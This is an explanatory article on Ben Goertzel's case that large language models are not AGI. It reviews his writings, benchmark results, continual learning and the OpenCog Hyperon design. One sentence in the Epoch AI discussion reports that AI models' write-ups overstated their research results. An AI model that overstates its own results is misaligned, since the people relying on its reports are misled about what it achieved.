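# Ben Goertzel's case that large language models are not artificial general intelligence

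## Goertzel's claim and the writings that make it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle tasks and situations far outside those its makers built or trained it for. Ben Goertzel, an American computer scientist with a doctorate in mathematics, did much to popularize the term. Since January 2023 he has argued that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are not AGI and will not become AGI by growing larger. He thinks they can be components of an AGI, but that the rest must come from other branches of AI, chiefly explicit reasoning with symbols and evolutionary search over computer programs.

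The term "artificial general intelligence" spread from a book of research papers with that title, which Goertzel edited and dates to 2005. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he recounts that several contributors took part in the discussion that led to the title, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The AGI conferences, which Goertzel has led since 2006, also helped spread the term. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used it in an article on AI and nanotechnology, so "popularised" is more accurate than "coined", the word Goertzel uses in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (2026).

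Goertzel also leads organisations that are building a rival to the approach he criticises. He co-designed OpenCog, an open-source AGI framework whose current version is OpenCog Hyperon, and heads the foundation behind it. He founded SingularityNET in 2017 to provide decentralised infrastructure for AGI, and he is chief executive of TrueAGI and of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. In 2026 he added OpenBGI, which pairs a foundation that governs the open-source code with a company that sells products built on it. His post announcing the venture, *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, contains one of his fullest recent statements against scaling and also appeals for investors and senior staff. In a debate that Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said of the big laboratories, "I think I can get there before these guys anyway." His stake in a rival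 approach does not make his argument wrong, but his reports on the progress of scaling and of his own system need support from people who do not share that stake. OpenAI's executives also have a stake when they announce that AGI has arrived.

### How a large language model works

An LLM is a neural network, usually of a design called a transformer, with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero if *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the penalty,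 and the program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many rounds of this on text from across the Internet, the network can be used to generate text. Software picks a token using the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Developers then tune the network by training it on sample conversations and applying reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When someone uses the released model, their question and any accompanying documents enter the context, the text that the network takes as input. The model can pick up a pattern from the context and apply it, but this does not change its weights, which normally stay fixed after release.

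Two additions have changed these systems since Goertzel first wrote about them. The first is reasoning training, which became widely known with the release of OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for long written working that ends in a correct answer, mostly on problems where a program can check the result. The second is tool use. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it in a web browser, code interpreter or proof checker, and the output is added to the context for the next step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 model of that name combines large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and operates computers and browsers.

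### The writings in order

Goertzel makes the case mainly on his Substack, *Eurykosmotron*, with one long paper behind it.

- January 18, 2023: in *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?*, Goertzel answers "not much" and describes ChatGPT as a new sort of narrow AI.
- September 20, 2023: *Generative AI vs. AGI* examines the LLMs of that summer as cognitive systems and traces their practical weaknesses to missing parts of their architecture.
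- October 2 and 3, 2024: Goertzel responds to o1 with two posts, "GPT o1 -- A Big Step, But Not Exactly Towards AGI" and "GPT o1 Does Not Know What It's Doing", the latter built around a simple Python coding example.
- August 2025: an essay on GPT-5 Pro, which survives in long quotations in TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI*, praises the model's engineering and denies that experience or observation grounds its knowledge.
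- October 1, 2025: "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong" replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on extinction risk from AI.
- January 26, 2026: *Nine Predictions* says that further scaling of current LLMs "likely won't deliver" AGI.
- About May 2026: the OpenBGI post says that the illusion of scaling as the road to AGI is fading.
- By late June 2026: the debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates*, covers what LLMs lack as well as AI risk.
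- September 14 and 15, 2026: Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) attacks a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, and Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) attacks the publicity around a researcher who resigned from Anthropic. Their subject is the politics of AI risk.

### What he means by general intelligence

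Goertzel does not think AGI has a precise definition, or that the field suffers much from lacking one. He points out that biologists study viruses without a precise definition of life. In the 2023 paper, he uses the term for a system that is not tied to a highly specific set of tasks, applies what it has learned to contexts very different from any it has encountered, and interprets its task in light of the wider world.

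Goertzel uses the term "human-capable AGI" for what most people call human-level AI. He means a general intelligence at least as able as people on every significant dimension of human intelligence. Computers already surpass people at arithmetic and much else, so a machine that matched people in everything else would far exceed them in some areas, and "human-level" would describe it poorly. A system that falls short on even one major dimension, such as learning on the job, does not qualify.

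Goertzel considers LLMs closed-scope AI because their abilities stay within a fixed subset of the tasks that people have already put on the Internet. That range is wider than any one person's, so the models do not look narrow to their users. He considers human intelligence open-ended, and his evidence is that many tasks now on the Internet are ones that nobody knew how to do a hundred years ago. A weakness of this comparison is that few individuals would pass the same test. Those new tasks came from millions of people building on one another's work over generations, while the LLM is a single system trained on a snapshot.

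How an LLM fares also depends on which theory of intelligence one brings to it. The 2023 paper goes through five.

| Theory | What counts as general intelligence | Goertzel's verdict on the LLMs of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic (Nils Nilsson) | The ability to learn most of the jobs that people do for pay | With better grounding and suitable interfaces, arguably "quite close" to human-capable AGI |
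| Psychological (Howard Gardner) | Several distinct intelligences, from linguistic to interpersonal | Strong in language, mediocre to hopeless elsewhere |
| Mathematical (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter) | Average success across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones | Unclear against one person, far below humanity as a whole |
| Adaptationist (Pei Wang) | Adaptation to the environment with limited resources | Able to cope with fairly minor variations on the training data; well below people, singly or together |
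| System-theoretic (David Weinbaum, known as Weaver) | Keeping an identity while transforming oneself in unpredictable conditions | Too rigid in architecture |

So before reasoning training existed, Goertzel thought LLM-centred systems might come close to AGI by Nilsson's standard. His case that they are not AGI depends on the stricter theories.

Goertzel's case also depends on what he called in 2014 the "core AGI hypothesis", the idea that building an intelligence with broad scope and strong generalisation is qualitatively different from building a narrower one. Closed scope alone would not show that LLMs are a dead end, since engineers might widen the scope a little each year until it covered everything important, but the hypothesis rules that route out. Goertzel presents it as the working assumption of most researchers around the AGI conferences. He acknowledges that people who came to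 AGI through the recent success of deep neural networks tend to expect present systems to develop step by step into human-capable ones instead.

The paper covers systems that Goertzel calls by the acronym CILLM, for "contemporary interactive large language model". The term includes ChatGPT and its competitors, chatbots built on top of them, and versions tuned for particular behaviour. It also includes hybrids that add other software, such as the mathematics engine Wolfram Alpha, provided that the LLM does most of the coordinating and most of the talking to the user. It excludes systems in which the LLM is one part among several, supplies less than half of the intelligence and does not run the rest. Future LLMs with a radically new element, such as joint training with a large knowledge graph or a replacement for backpropagation, are also excluded.

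Judging from public descriptions, reasoning models still fall inside this boundary, because reinforcement learning adjusts the same kind of network by the same kind of procedure. Coding agents are harder to place. Goertzel conceded in 2023 that borderline cases could make his category meaningless, but he saw none at the time. In 2026 he told Shapira that Anthropic's Claude Code surrounds its LLM with 600,000 lines of "neural-symbolic hackery". The LLM still decides what to do next, which would make Claude Code a CILLM, yet Goertzel gives the surrounding software much of the credit without offering a way to measure how much each contributes.

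### Three strengths of the same claim

In January 2023 Goertzel wrote that the approach behind ChatGPT and all other modern deep neural networks, in both architecture and algorithms, was incapable of human-level general intelligence "by its basic nature". He argued that cognition consists of reasoning, modelling, planning, acting and imagining as well as learning, and that how a mind integrates them matters most. A single human-capable system made from a deep neural network would refute his claim, whatever it cost to build. Goertzel said that a more truthful ChatGPT might do well on IQ tests, school exams and the Turing test, but that this would show little, because success on those tests goes with deeper understanding in people and need not do so in a machine with a different architecture. His point about tests is reasonable, but he named no test that would count.

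Goertzel has since given up the impossibility claim. He already expressed doubt about it in the same post, where he granted that a nearly infinite body of text might hold an implicit model of the whole world in the relations between its words. In the OpenBGI post he goes further and accepts that next-token prediction could, in theory and with unlimited resources, lead to superhuman general intelligence.

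In September 2023, Goertzel argued that LLM-centred systems are not a viable route to human-capable AGI "in practical terms given realizable amounts of compute resources". The claim would be false if such a system reached human-capable AGI using an amount of compute that someone had actually paid for. Short of that, the evidence has to come from trends. In the OpenBGI post, Goertzel asserts that a tenfold increase in training compute now yields roughly a twofold improvement on benchmarks, but not in the kinds of generalisation that matter. He gives no data for this ratio. He also gives no figure for "realizable", so each failure to reach AGI at one scale leaves open whether the next scale would succeed.

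A September 2026 result bears on the part of Goertzel's claim about generalisation. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the system must work out the goal. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report from the AGI Society, which Goertzel heads, records that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence against the idea that LLM-centred systems manage only slight variations on their training data. It falls well short of showing human capability on every dimension, and the benchmark's makers warn against treating a top score as proof of AGI.

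By 2026 Goertzel was mainly emphasizing the LLM's place within a larger system. He described it to Shapira as "an amazing knowledge oracle" that can plug into the primary cognitive loop, and said that LLMs "in their current form" are not the centre. He had made a similar point in January 2023, when he wrote that neural networks could form part of an AGI but "not the main cognitive part". A system as capable as a human in which the LLM plainly does the coordinating and most of the work would count against this view. One test would be to substitute a weaker LLM while keeping the surrounding software, then keep the original LLM with weaker software, and compare how much performance falls in each case. The two Astra scores show how hard the result might be to interpret. A software change raised the score by 37 points, but it only let the model keep its own earlier reasoning. Unless the parties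 agree beforehand on what counts as the centre of a system, Goertzel could describe almost any successful LLM with tools as the hybrid he had been recommending.

### Between the off-ramp and the scaling camp

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. Goertzel told Shapira that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, would agree with LeCun on that point. He put those who expect AGI from larger LLMs with "a few bells and whistles" at the other extreme, and himself "sort of in the middle". Goertzel agrees with LeCun and Marcus that scaling will not suffice in practice, but differs from them in how much use he expects an AGI to make of an LLM.

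It has become harder to tell how far apart the two camps are. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the day of Astra's release that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. As the AGI Society observed, neither statement came with a definition or a test, and the field has no generally accepted one. Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), disputed that Astra's score was proof of AGI, but he found the model impressive. He also felt vindicated because it builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had urged the field to take for nearly a decade. He complained that outsiders know little about how Astra works. This lack of information is as much a problem for Goertzel's thesis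 as for Brockman's, because nobody outside OpenAI can be certain whether Astra is still the kind of system Goertzel wrote about in 2023.

In January 2023 Goertzel predicted that by the mid or late 2020s the enthusiasm for LLMs would look "quaint and ridiculous". Near the end of 2026 it does not, though the forecast has a few years left to run. His forecast about AI in mathematics has been more accurate. In January 2026 he expected AI to contribute to long-unsolved problems within the year, possibly including the Clay Millennium Prize problems, and in September OpenAI announced a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Goertzel expected such results while still denying that scaled-up LLMs would become AGI, so mathematical success alone does not settle the dispute.

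## Grounding, reasoning and creativity: the gaps he names and the results since

Goertzel bases his case largely on the many errors by GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 that he collected in 2023. He traced most of them to a weak connection between words and the world, poor multi-step reasoning, and a lack of creativity. He expected later versions to correct individual errors, but he cared more about the pattern of successes and confusions across the whole category of systems. A fair test of his case therefore has to look at that pattern too.

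### Grounding

In one of his examples, a user asked ChatGPT for references on the mathematics of lists, and it returned five titles with authors and links, all invented. In a worse case, ChatGPT wrote that an American law professor had harassed a student on a class trip to Alaska that never took place, and it cited a *Washington Post* article that didn't exist.

Goertzel blames LLMs' false statements on their training objective, which is to predict probable continuations of text. A true statement that appears often in the training text will usually be a probable continuation. If the text contains no such statement, a false one that resembles true ones may be the most probable, and nothing in the network checks it against the facts. He calls this a lack of symbol grounding. In January 2023, he wrote that LLMs had "nothing like a coherent, manipulable inner model of the world".

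By September he had softened this. He defined a world model as a part of a system whose parts correspond to parts of the world, with the key relationships preserved, and he accepted that a transformer can learn one from prediction alone. His example was OthelloGPT, a network that researchers trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, without any information about the board. They then successfully trained a second network to work out the contents of each square from the first one's internal activity. But Goertzel argued that the Othello board is tiny and the training games cover it thoroughly, whereas text covers real-world relationships only in part. He thought ChatGPT's models of real domains were inconsistent patchworks. He cites the physicist Matt Hodgson, who found that GPT-3.5 explained well-known physics reliably but failed at detailed calculations for a specific case.

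This claim is weaker than his first one. Poor coverage is a shortage of data or experience, which developers may be able to reduce without replacing the network. Some researchers also think models can learn more from text than Goertzel allows. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, argues that predicting the next word is a special task because it demands considerable knowledge of the world.

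Goertzel suggested partial remedies, such as training the network jointly with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items. He thought a full remedy would need an architecture that compares hypotheses with reality at a basic level, using knowledge the system gained from its own experience of acting in the world. He also denied that stopping a chatbot from making things up would produce AGI, because a truthful chatbot would still be "repermuting and serving up chunks of human knowledge". A falling error rate therefore cannot refute his main claim, and the invented references are only weak evidence for it.

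ARC-AGI-3 is a better test, because its game-like environments are new to the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra turned these environments into compact symbolic world models, wrote the game mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand language. Goertzel had said that a human student builds a model of an unfamiliar problem on the fly and reasons within it, and that GPT-4 did not. Astra built its models by acting and observing the results, which is a form of grounding.

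Goertzel's objection to the Othello result was that the training data covered the board thoroughly. That objection does not apply to environments that are new to the model, though he could answer that these are also small worlds. Game benchmarks also do not test his claim about the physical world. In his August 2025 essay, quoted by TechRadar, he placed LLMs far below a one-year-old child at grounding knowledge in experience.

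### Reasoning

For reasoning, Goertzel used letter puzzles that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had tried on GPT-3. Each puzzle shows abc changing to abd, and the solver has to make the matching change to another string.

| String to change | A sensible answer | GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| pqr | pqs | Usually right on puzzles of this kind |
| xyz | xya or xyd | xye |
| pqrstuvwx | pqrstuvwy | qrstuvyz |
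| rqp | rqo | rqe |

The puzzle with xyz is awkward because no letter follows z. Goertzel accepts two answers: xya, which wraps around to the start of the alphabet, and the more literal xyd, which replaces the last letter with d. He could find no sensible rule that produces the network's answer, xye. He concluded that the network had no concept of a next letter and was interpolating between similar puzzles in its training text, and that it gave a meaningless answer because "it cannot think".

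A few puzzles tried on one model are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. GPT-3's success on the simple ones is at least as consistent with a fragile grasp of alphabetical order as with none. Goertzel had not tried the puzzles on ChatGPT, though he was confident it would share GPT-3's limitations.

GPT-3's answers are out of date, but ARC-AGI-3 similarly requires a system to infer rules from a few observations and apply them in new situations. Until recently, results on that benchmark supported Goertzel's pessimism. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Both models were released before Astra reached 62.7% with the standard test software.

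Goertzel attributes failures on longer problems to accumulating errors. In one school contest question, the least common multiple of *n* and 18 is 180, the greatest common divisor of *n* and 45 is 15, and the task is to find the sum of the digits of *n*. (The number is 60, so the answer is 6.) ChatGPT began with a correct equation but then concluded that the greatest common divisor of *n* and 18 was 5, which does not divide 18. An error like this invalidates the steps that follow. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a chain of *k* steps has probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup> of being right. At 95% per step, a 50-step argument succeeds only about 8% of the time. Goertzel wrote that it was "very intuitively clear" to him that no variation on transformers would reach the level of PhD research in this kind of reasoning.

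He also made a more cautious argument from the theory of computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. Goertzel cites Hahn's 2020 finding that transformers cannot handle hierarchical structures, like deeply nested brackets, unless the network grows with the length of the input. Genetic programming and logical reasoning, two methods Goertzel favours, do not have this limit.

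However, he called the connection between this theory and the practical failures "fairly indirect" and described a way around the limit. Schuurmans showed in 2023 that an unmodified language model, given an external memory to read and write, can simulate a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. A reasoning model's written working serves a similar purpose, although the context has a maximum length. So the theoretical argument applies mainly to a network that must answer without intermediate steps.

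AI systems have since produced or helped produce proofs that involve long chains of reasoning, at or above the level his forecast ruled out for transformers. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

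Software work shows similar progress. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for current public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. If the risk of a fatal error is constant throughout a task, a one-hour horizon means a 50% chance of getting through each hour of work, and a 27-hour horizon means about 97.5%. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but it suggests that errors still compound as Goertzel described, though slowly enough to allow much longer work.

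### Creativity

Goertzel attributes both the banality of LLM writing and its fabrications to training that rewards probable continuations, which are seldom the interesting ones. He asked ChatGPT for a poem on the beauty of failure in the style of beat poetry, then for one without rhyme, one without stanzas, and finally something less clichéd. It kept producing tidy, sentimental stanzas, which he compared with Allen Ginsberg's "Ode to Failure".

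In his work as a musician, Goertzel had also trained smaller transformers on the fiction of Philip K. Dick and on his own writing. He found their lyrics more interesting than GPT-4's poems, though he still dismissed them as "bald imitation". Those networks predict tokens too, so at least part of the banality of GPT-4's poems must come from the choice of training text and the tuning of chatbots.

His collaborator Alexey Potapov made the claim more specific. An image model can draw neon pink grass by combining visual features it has seen separately. But Potapov doubted that a neural network could work out from the concepts of a spaceship and gravity how a ship might use gravity to manoeuvre, because that requires combining the structures of the two concepts.

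By this standard, some AI mathematics looks creative. Schneier, in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, describes how an AI used algebraic number theory to find a counterexample in a problem that specialists in that field had no particular reason to look at. He considers spotting such connections a form of creativity, but adds that none of the results he discusses required an extensive new theory.

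Reports of successes also leave out the failures. OpenAI reported that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems, for less than $2,000 each, whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. People also still choose most of the problems. VentureBeat notes that human researchers set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. This fits Goertzel's argument that human goals grow out of a person's life and change with it. He connected the failure of LLMs as artists and innovators to their lack of any such context.

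The best evidence for his view comes from AI research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. The models' write-ups overstated their results, so the problem with truthfulness also remains. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

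In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which is close to what Goertzel means by shallow recombination.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from a shortage of ideas. A proof checker gives a clear answer quickly, while testing a new training method takes expensive experiments, so models may be weaker at judging ideas than at producing them. Few human researchers could invent a strong training method on request, either. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it still lacks a creative spark. He would find it harder to say this of the models that proved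 the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open for 35 years.

### From mistakes to missing parts

When a language model makes a mistake, Goertzel infers that it lacks an ability, and from this that its architecture cannot supply that ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* objects to a similar argument by Gary Marcus. It argues that people have no pure world model either, only messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well. If so, a ridiculous mistake would show that a model's approximation is poor, and more training might improve it.

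Later results on Goertzel's examples mostly support this objection. In June 2023 the logician Selmer Bringsjord presented a question that GPT-4 could not answer: find an integer *n* such that if *n* is prime, then every positive integer is prime. Any non-prime integer, such as 4, works because a conditional statement is true when its first half is false. Goertzel reported in his paper, dated that September, that GPT-4 could by then answer correctly with a plug-in for running code.

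Still, the uneven pattern Goertzel told readers to watch for has not disappeared. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Unevenness shows that these systems differ from people, but it does not identify a missing part or show that training cannot supply it.

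Goertzel has a stronger case when he warns that success can mislead. GPT-3.5 solved 92% of a set of puzzles about characters with false beliefs, roughly the level of a nine-year-old. But many such puzzles are online, and on another test GPT-4 scored only 60% on questions about mental states and reality. More broadly, Goertzel still argues that good scores on tests made for people can mislead about machines. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the opposite approach and bases its measure on the psychology of human intelligence testing.

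If Goertzel is right about this, wrong answers are much weaker evidence too. A machine that fails a puzzle most people find easy may have an unfamiliar kind of understanding, so the letter-string results prove little. His reply also does not apply to the proof of an open conjecture, which is a finished piece of research rather than a proxy for the ability to do research.

The AGI Society's September comparison shows that the choice of test is still unsettled. It assesses Astra against proposals ranging from Alan Turing's imitation game to ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Apart from ARC-AGI-3, the Astra scores it cites range from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain from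 the system's design. The comparison table includes evidence for this test only from earlier GPT models.

The comparison names no individual author. The AGI Society's *Leadership & Board* page lists Goertzel as chair of the board. Its other members include Pei Wang and Marcus Hutter, two of the theorists whose definitions of intelligence he reviewed in 2023. The comparison is therefore not an independent check on his case, though it is a useful collection of tests.

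### Whether added software counts for him or against him

Goertzel also replies that recent gains come from software around the LLM. He told Shapira that the key in mathematics and programming is a loop that joins the LLM to a code interpreter or a formal verifier. He said this software is "providing grounding in reality, which the LLM itself doesn't do".

Verification can make a long argument much more reliable. In the earlier 50-step example, each step has a 95% chance of success, so the whole argument succeeds only 8% of the time. If a perfect checker tests every step and allows three independent attempts, a step fails only when all three attempts fail, which happens once in 8,000 cases. The whole argument then succeeds more than 99% of the time. Real attempts are not independent and few checkers are perfect, but verification still helps.

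Other evidence favours hybrids. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the defining theme of that year's competition as the refinement loop, which uses a feedback signal to repeatedly improve a program for each task. Some of these loops use evolutionary program synthesis, a method Goertzel has long recommended. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies are coming to see combining machine learning's insights with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

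A checker only accepts or rejects a proof, though, and something else has to find it. ARC-AGI-3 scores allow a rough division of the credit between a model and its harness, the software that controls the model's tools, memory and context. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes Astra's 99.9% to the harness, but most of the rise came with the new model. Astra scored about 62 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the standard harness, assuming that ARC Prize did not alter that harness much in between. Changing the harness added 37 points, while the cost of the run fell from $26,000 to $19,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled when its reasoning was retained and its long conversations were compacted.

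The reply is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's 2023 definition, which counted a hybrid as an LLM system if the LLM did most of the coordinating. An LLM that writes a proof, sends it to Lean and revises it after an error fits that description. Goertzel applied the definition this way himself when he cited poor results on SciBench, a set of university science problems on which LLMs with plug-ins scored no more than 36%, as evidence of the limits of LLMs. By the same standard, the successes of LLMs with tools in 2026 should count in favour of LLMs. The exception is a system in which another program directs the search and the LLM only supplies candidates, though outsiders often cannot tell which kind of system a laboratory has used.

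Goertzel's forecast that enthusiasm for LLMs would soon look quaint has proved only partly right. He compared that enthusiasm with the AI field's embrace of expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, between the late 1970s and early 1990s, when most researchers dismissed multilayer neural networks. He expected the "glib dismissal of subtler AGI approaches" to age just as badly. Enthusiasm for LLMs has since grown. Axios reported that Brockman called Astra a "generational leap", and the proofs of local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis followed within three months. Goertzel was more accurate about the other approaches, since proof checkers, program search and explicit symbolic models now contribute to some of the most striking results. But they have mostly served as tools an LLM calls or models it writes, whereas he had expected the LLM to be one "mind lobe" within a broader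 framework.

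## Memory, continual learning and the Hyperon design

An LLM with tools can now do research, but its network learns nothing from the work. Goertzel considers this one of the main reasons an LLM cannot be the centre of an AGI. His alternative, OpenCog Hyperon, centres on a memory that the system can rewrite as it learns.

### Learning after release

An LLM that does a job for a month still has the weights it started with, and it loses what it picked up from its context when that context ends, whereas a person keeps learning from the job. Goertzel told Shapira that learning and thinking are intertwined in the brain. He does not expect AGI to come from a model that developers train, freeze and eventually replace.

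One practical reason developers freeze the weights is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on new material. A network uses the same weights for many abilities, and ordinary training changes them only to reduce the error on the current examples. If those examples are all legal documents, training does nothing to preserve its ability to answer chemistry questions. Mixing old material into the new training data limits the damage, but this is expensive and suits occasional updates better than constant learning. Goertzel doubts that scale will solve the problem. He said that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, was training larger systems that still forgot.

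Commercial products work around frozen weights with external memory. Software saves notes or past conversations, searches them for relevant passages and adds those to the context. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes one example, OpenClaw, a program that turns an LLM into an agent and keeps the agent's identity and memory in editable text files, so a user can replace the LLM and keep the rest. The agent often compresses its memory file, because a long one can impair its work. Goertzel calls external memory a way of "hacking around" the limitation, sensible for a company in a hurry but not for building AGI. In 2023 he argued that a crudely attached memory would not let an LLM pursue complex goals over long periods.

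Recent research suggests that LLMs may be able to learn continually without a new architecture. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and measured how much it forgot. When they updated all the weights, its score on an older set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. When they updated only the memory slots that the new facts activated unusually strongly, the model learned as much and its score fell by 11%. An 11% loss would still be serious if it recurred with every update, and learning facts is easier to measure than learning a job. But the experiment shows that how much a model forgets depends heavily on which weights the training changes.

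Goertzel's own 2023 paper also weakens the case that frozen weights are a permanent barrier. In it, he listed external memory and gradual weight updates from new data among the modest changes he expected LLM companies to make. An LLM that updated its weights this way would still be the kind of system he was criticising. External memory can also achieve more than the word "hack" suggests. Astra, for example, scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning. Notes are probably less useful for skills that people learn through practice and cannot easily put into words.

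### A memory that holds facts and programs

Hyperon is a nearly complete rewrite of OpenCog. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the system's central component, the Atomspace, as a metagraph. An ordinary graph links nodes in pairs, which is enough to record that Fritz is a frog. A link in a metagraph can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links, so it can record that Sam doubts that Fritz is a frog. The developers call both nodes and links atoms, and an atom can carry further information, such as a probability.

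Programs in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, are also made of atoms and work mainly by matching patterns. Suppose the Atomspace contains the rule `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))` and the statement `(Fact (Human Plato))`. A query searches for a rule whose first half matches a known fact. The interpreter matches the two by substituting Plato for the variable `$x`, then makes the same substitution in the second half of the rule and returns `(Mortal Plato)`. Matching can also run in the other direction. If the Atomspace contains rules about what makes something green and some facts about Fritz, a query for what is green can return Fritz.

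Because the rules are atoms too, a MeTTa program can search, add or delete them, and so rewrite itself. A rule written in Python would be opaque to the rest of the system. MeTTa can still call outside code through special atoms, which may contain anything from an arithmetic function to a neural network.

Several methods share this memory:

- **Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN)** draw conclusions from uncertain statements and attach a number to each one.
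- **Evolutionary search** generates many small programs, scores them against a goal, and produces new ones by altering and combining the best.
- **Attention allocation** decides which atoms deserve computing time. Each atom has a short-term and a long-term importance, which the software treats like two currencies. Atoms that contribute to current goals earn more and pass some on to atoms linked with them. Those above a threshold form the system's working memory.

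Goertzel calls the way these methods should cooperate "cognitive synergy". When one method makes no progress, the system translates its partial result into a form that another can use. Logical reasoning might need this help because a reasoner with a large memory can take a vast number of valid steps, most of them useless. Goertzel and colleagues call choosing among these steps the biggest challenge for every logical reasoning system. They propose to start with simple problems and search the records for sequences of steps that worked. The system would then infer why they worked and apply the lesson to slightly harder problems. Attention allocation could narrow the choice further. In 2023 this was still mostly a plan, and they expected it to need large scale to succeed.

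The design has kept changing at a basic level. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes a new core for Hyperon in which rewrite rules act on one another somewhat like molecules in a chemical reaction, and a form of predictive coding guides them towards goals. It argues that giving every method a common interpretation of probability is a good start but does not integrate the methods closely enough. It describes its suggested formalism for connecting them as a "current hypothesis".

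### One inference with numbers

PLN's deduction rule shows what explicit reasoning offers. Suppose that 80% of a town's nurses work nights and 90% of all its night workers sleep badly. Night workers make up 20% of the population, and people who sleep badly make up 30%. The system has to estimate what share of the nurses sleep badly.

If the nurses on nights sleep like other night workers, they contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the estimate. For the other nurses, the system needs the rate of bad sleep among people who do not work nights. Night workers who sleep badly make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the town. The remaining bad sleepers make up 0.12 of the town and are among the 0.8 who do not work nights, so the rate for that group is 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.15. The nurses on days contribute 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, which brings the estimate to 0.75.

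With A for nurses, B for night workers and C for people who sleep badly, the rule is:

s(AC) = s(AB)s(BC) + (1 − s(AB))(s(C) − s(B)s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

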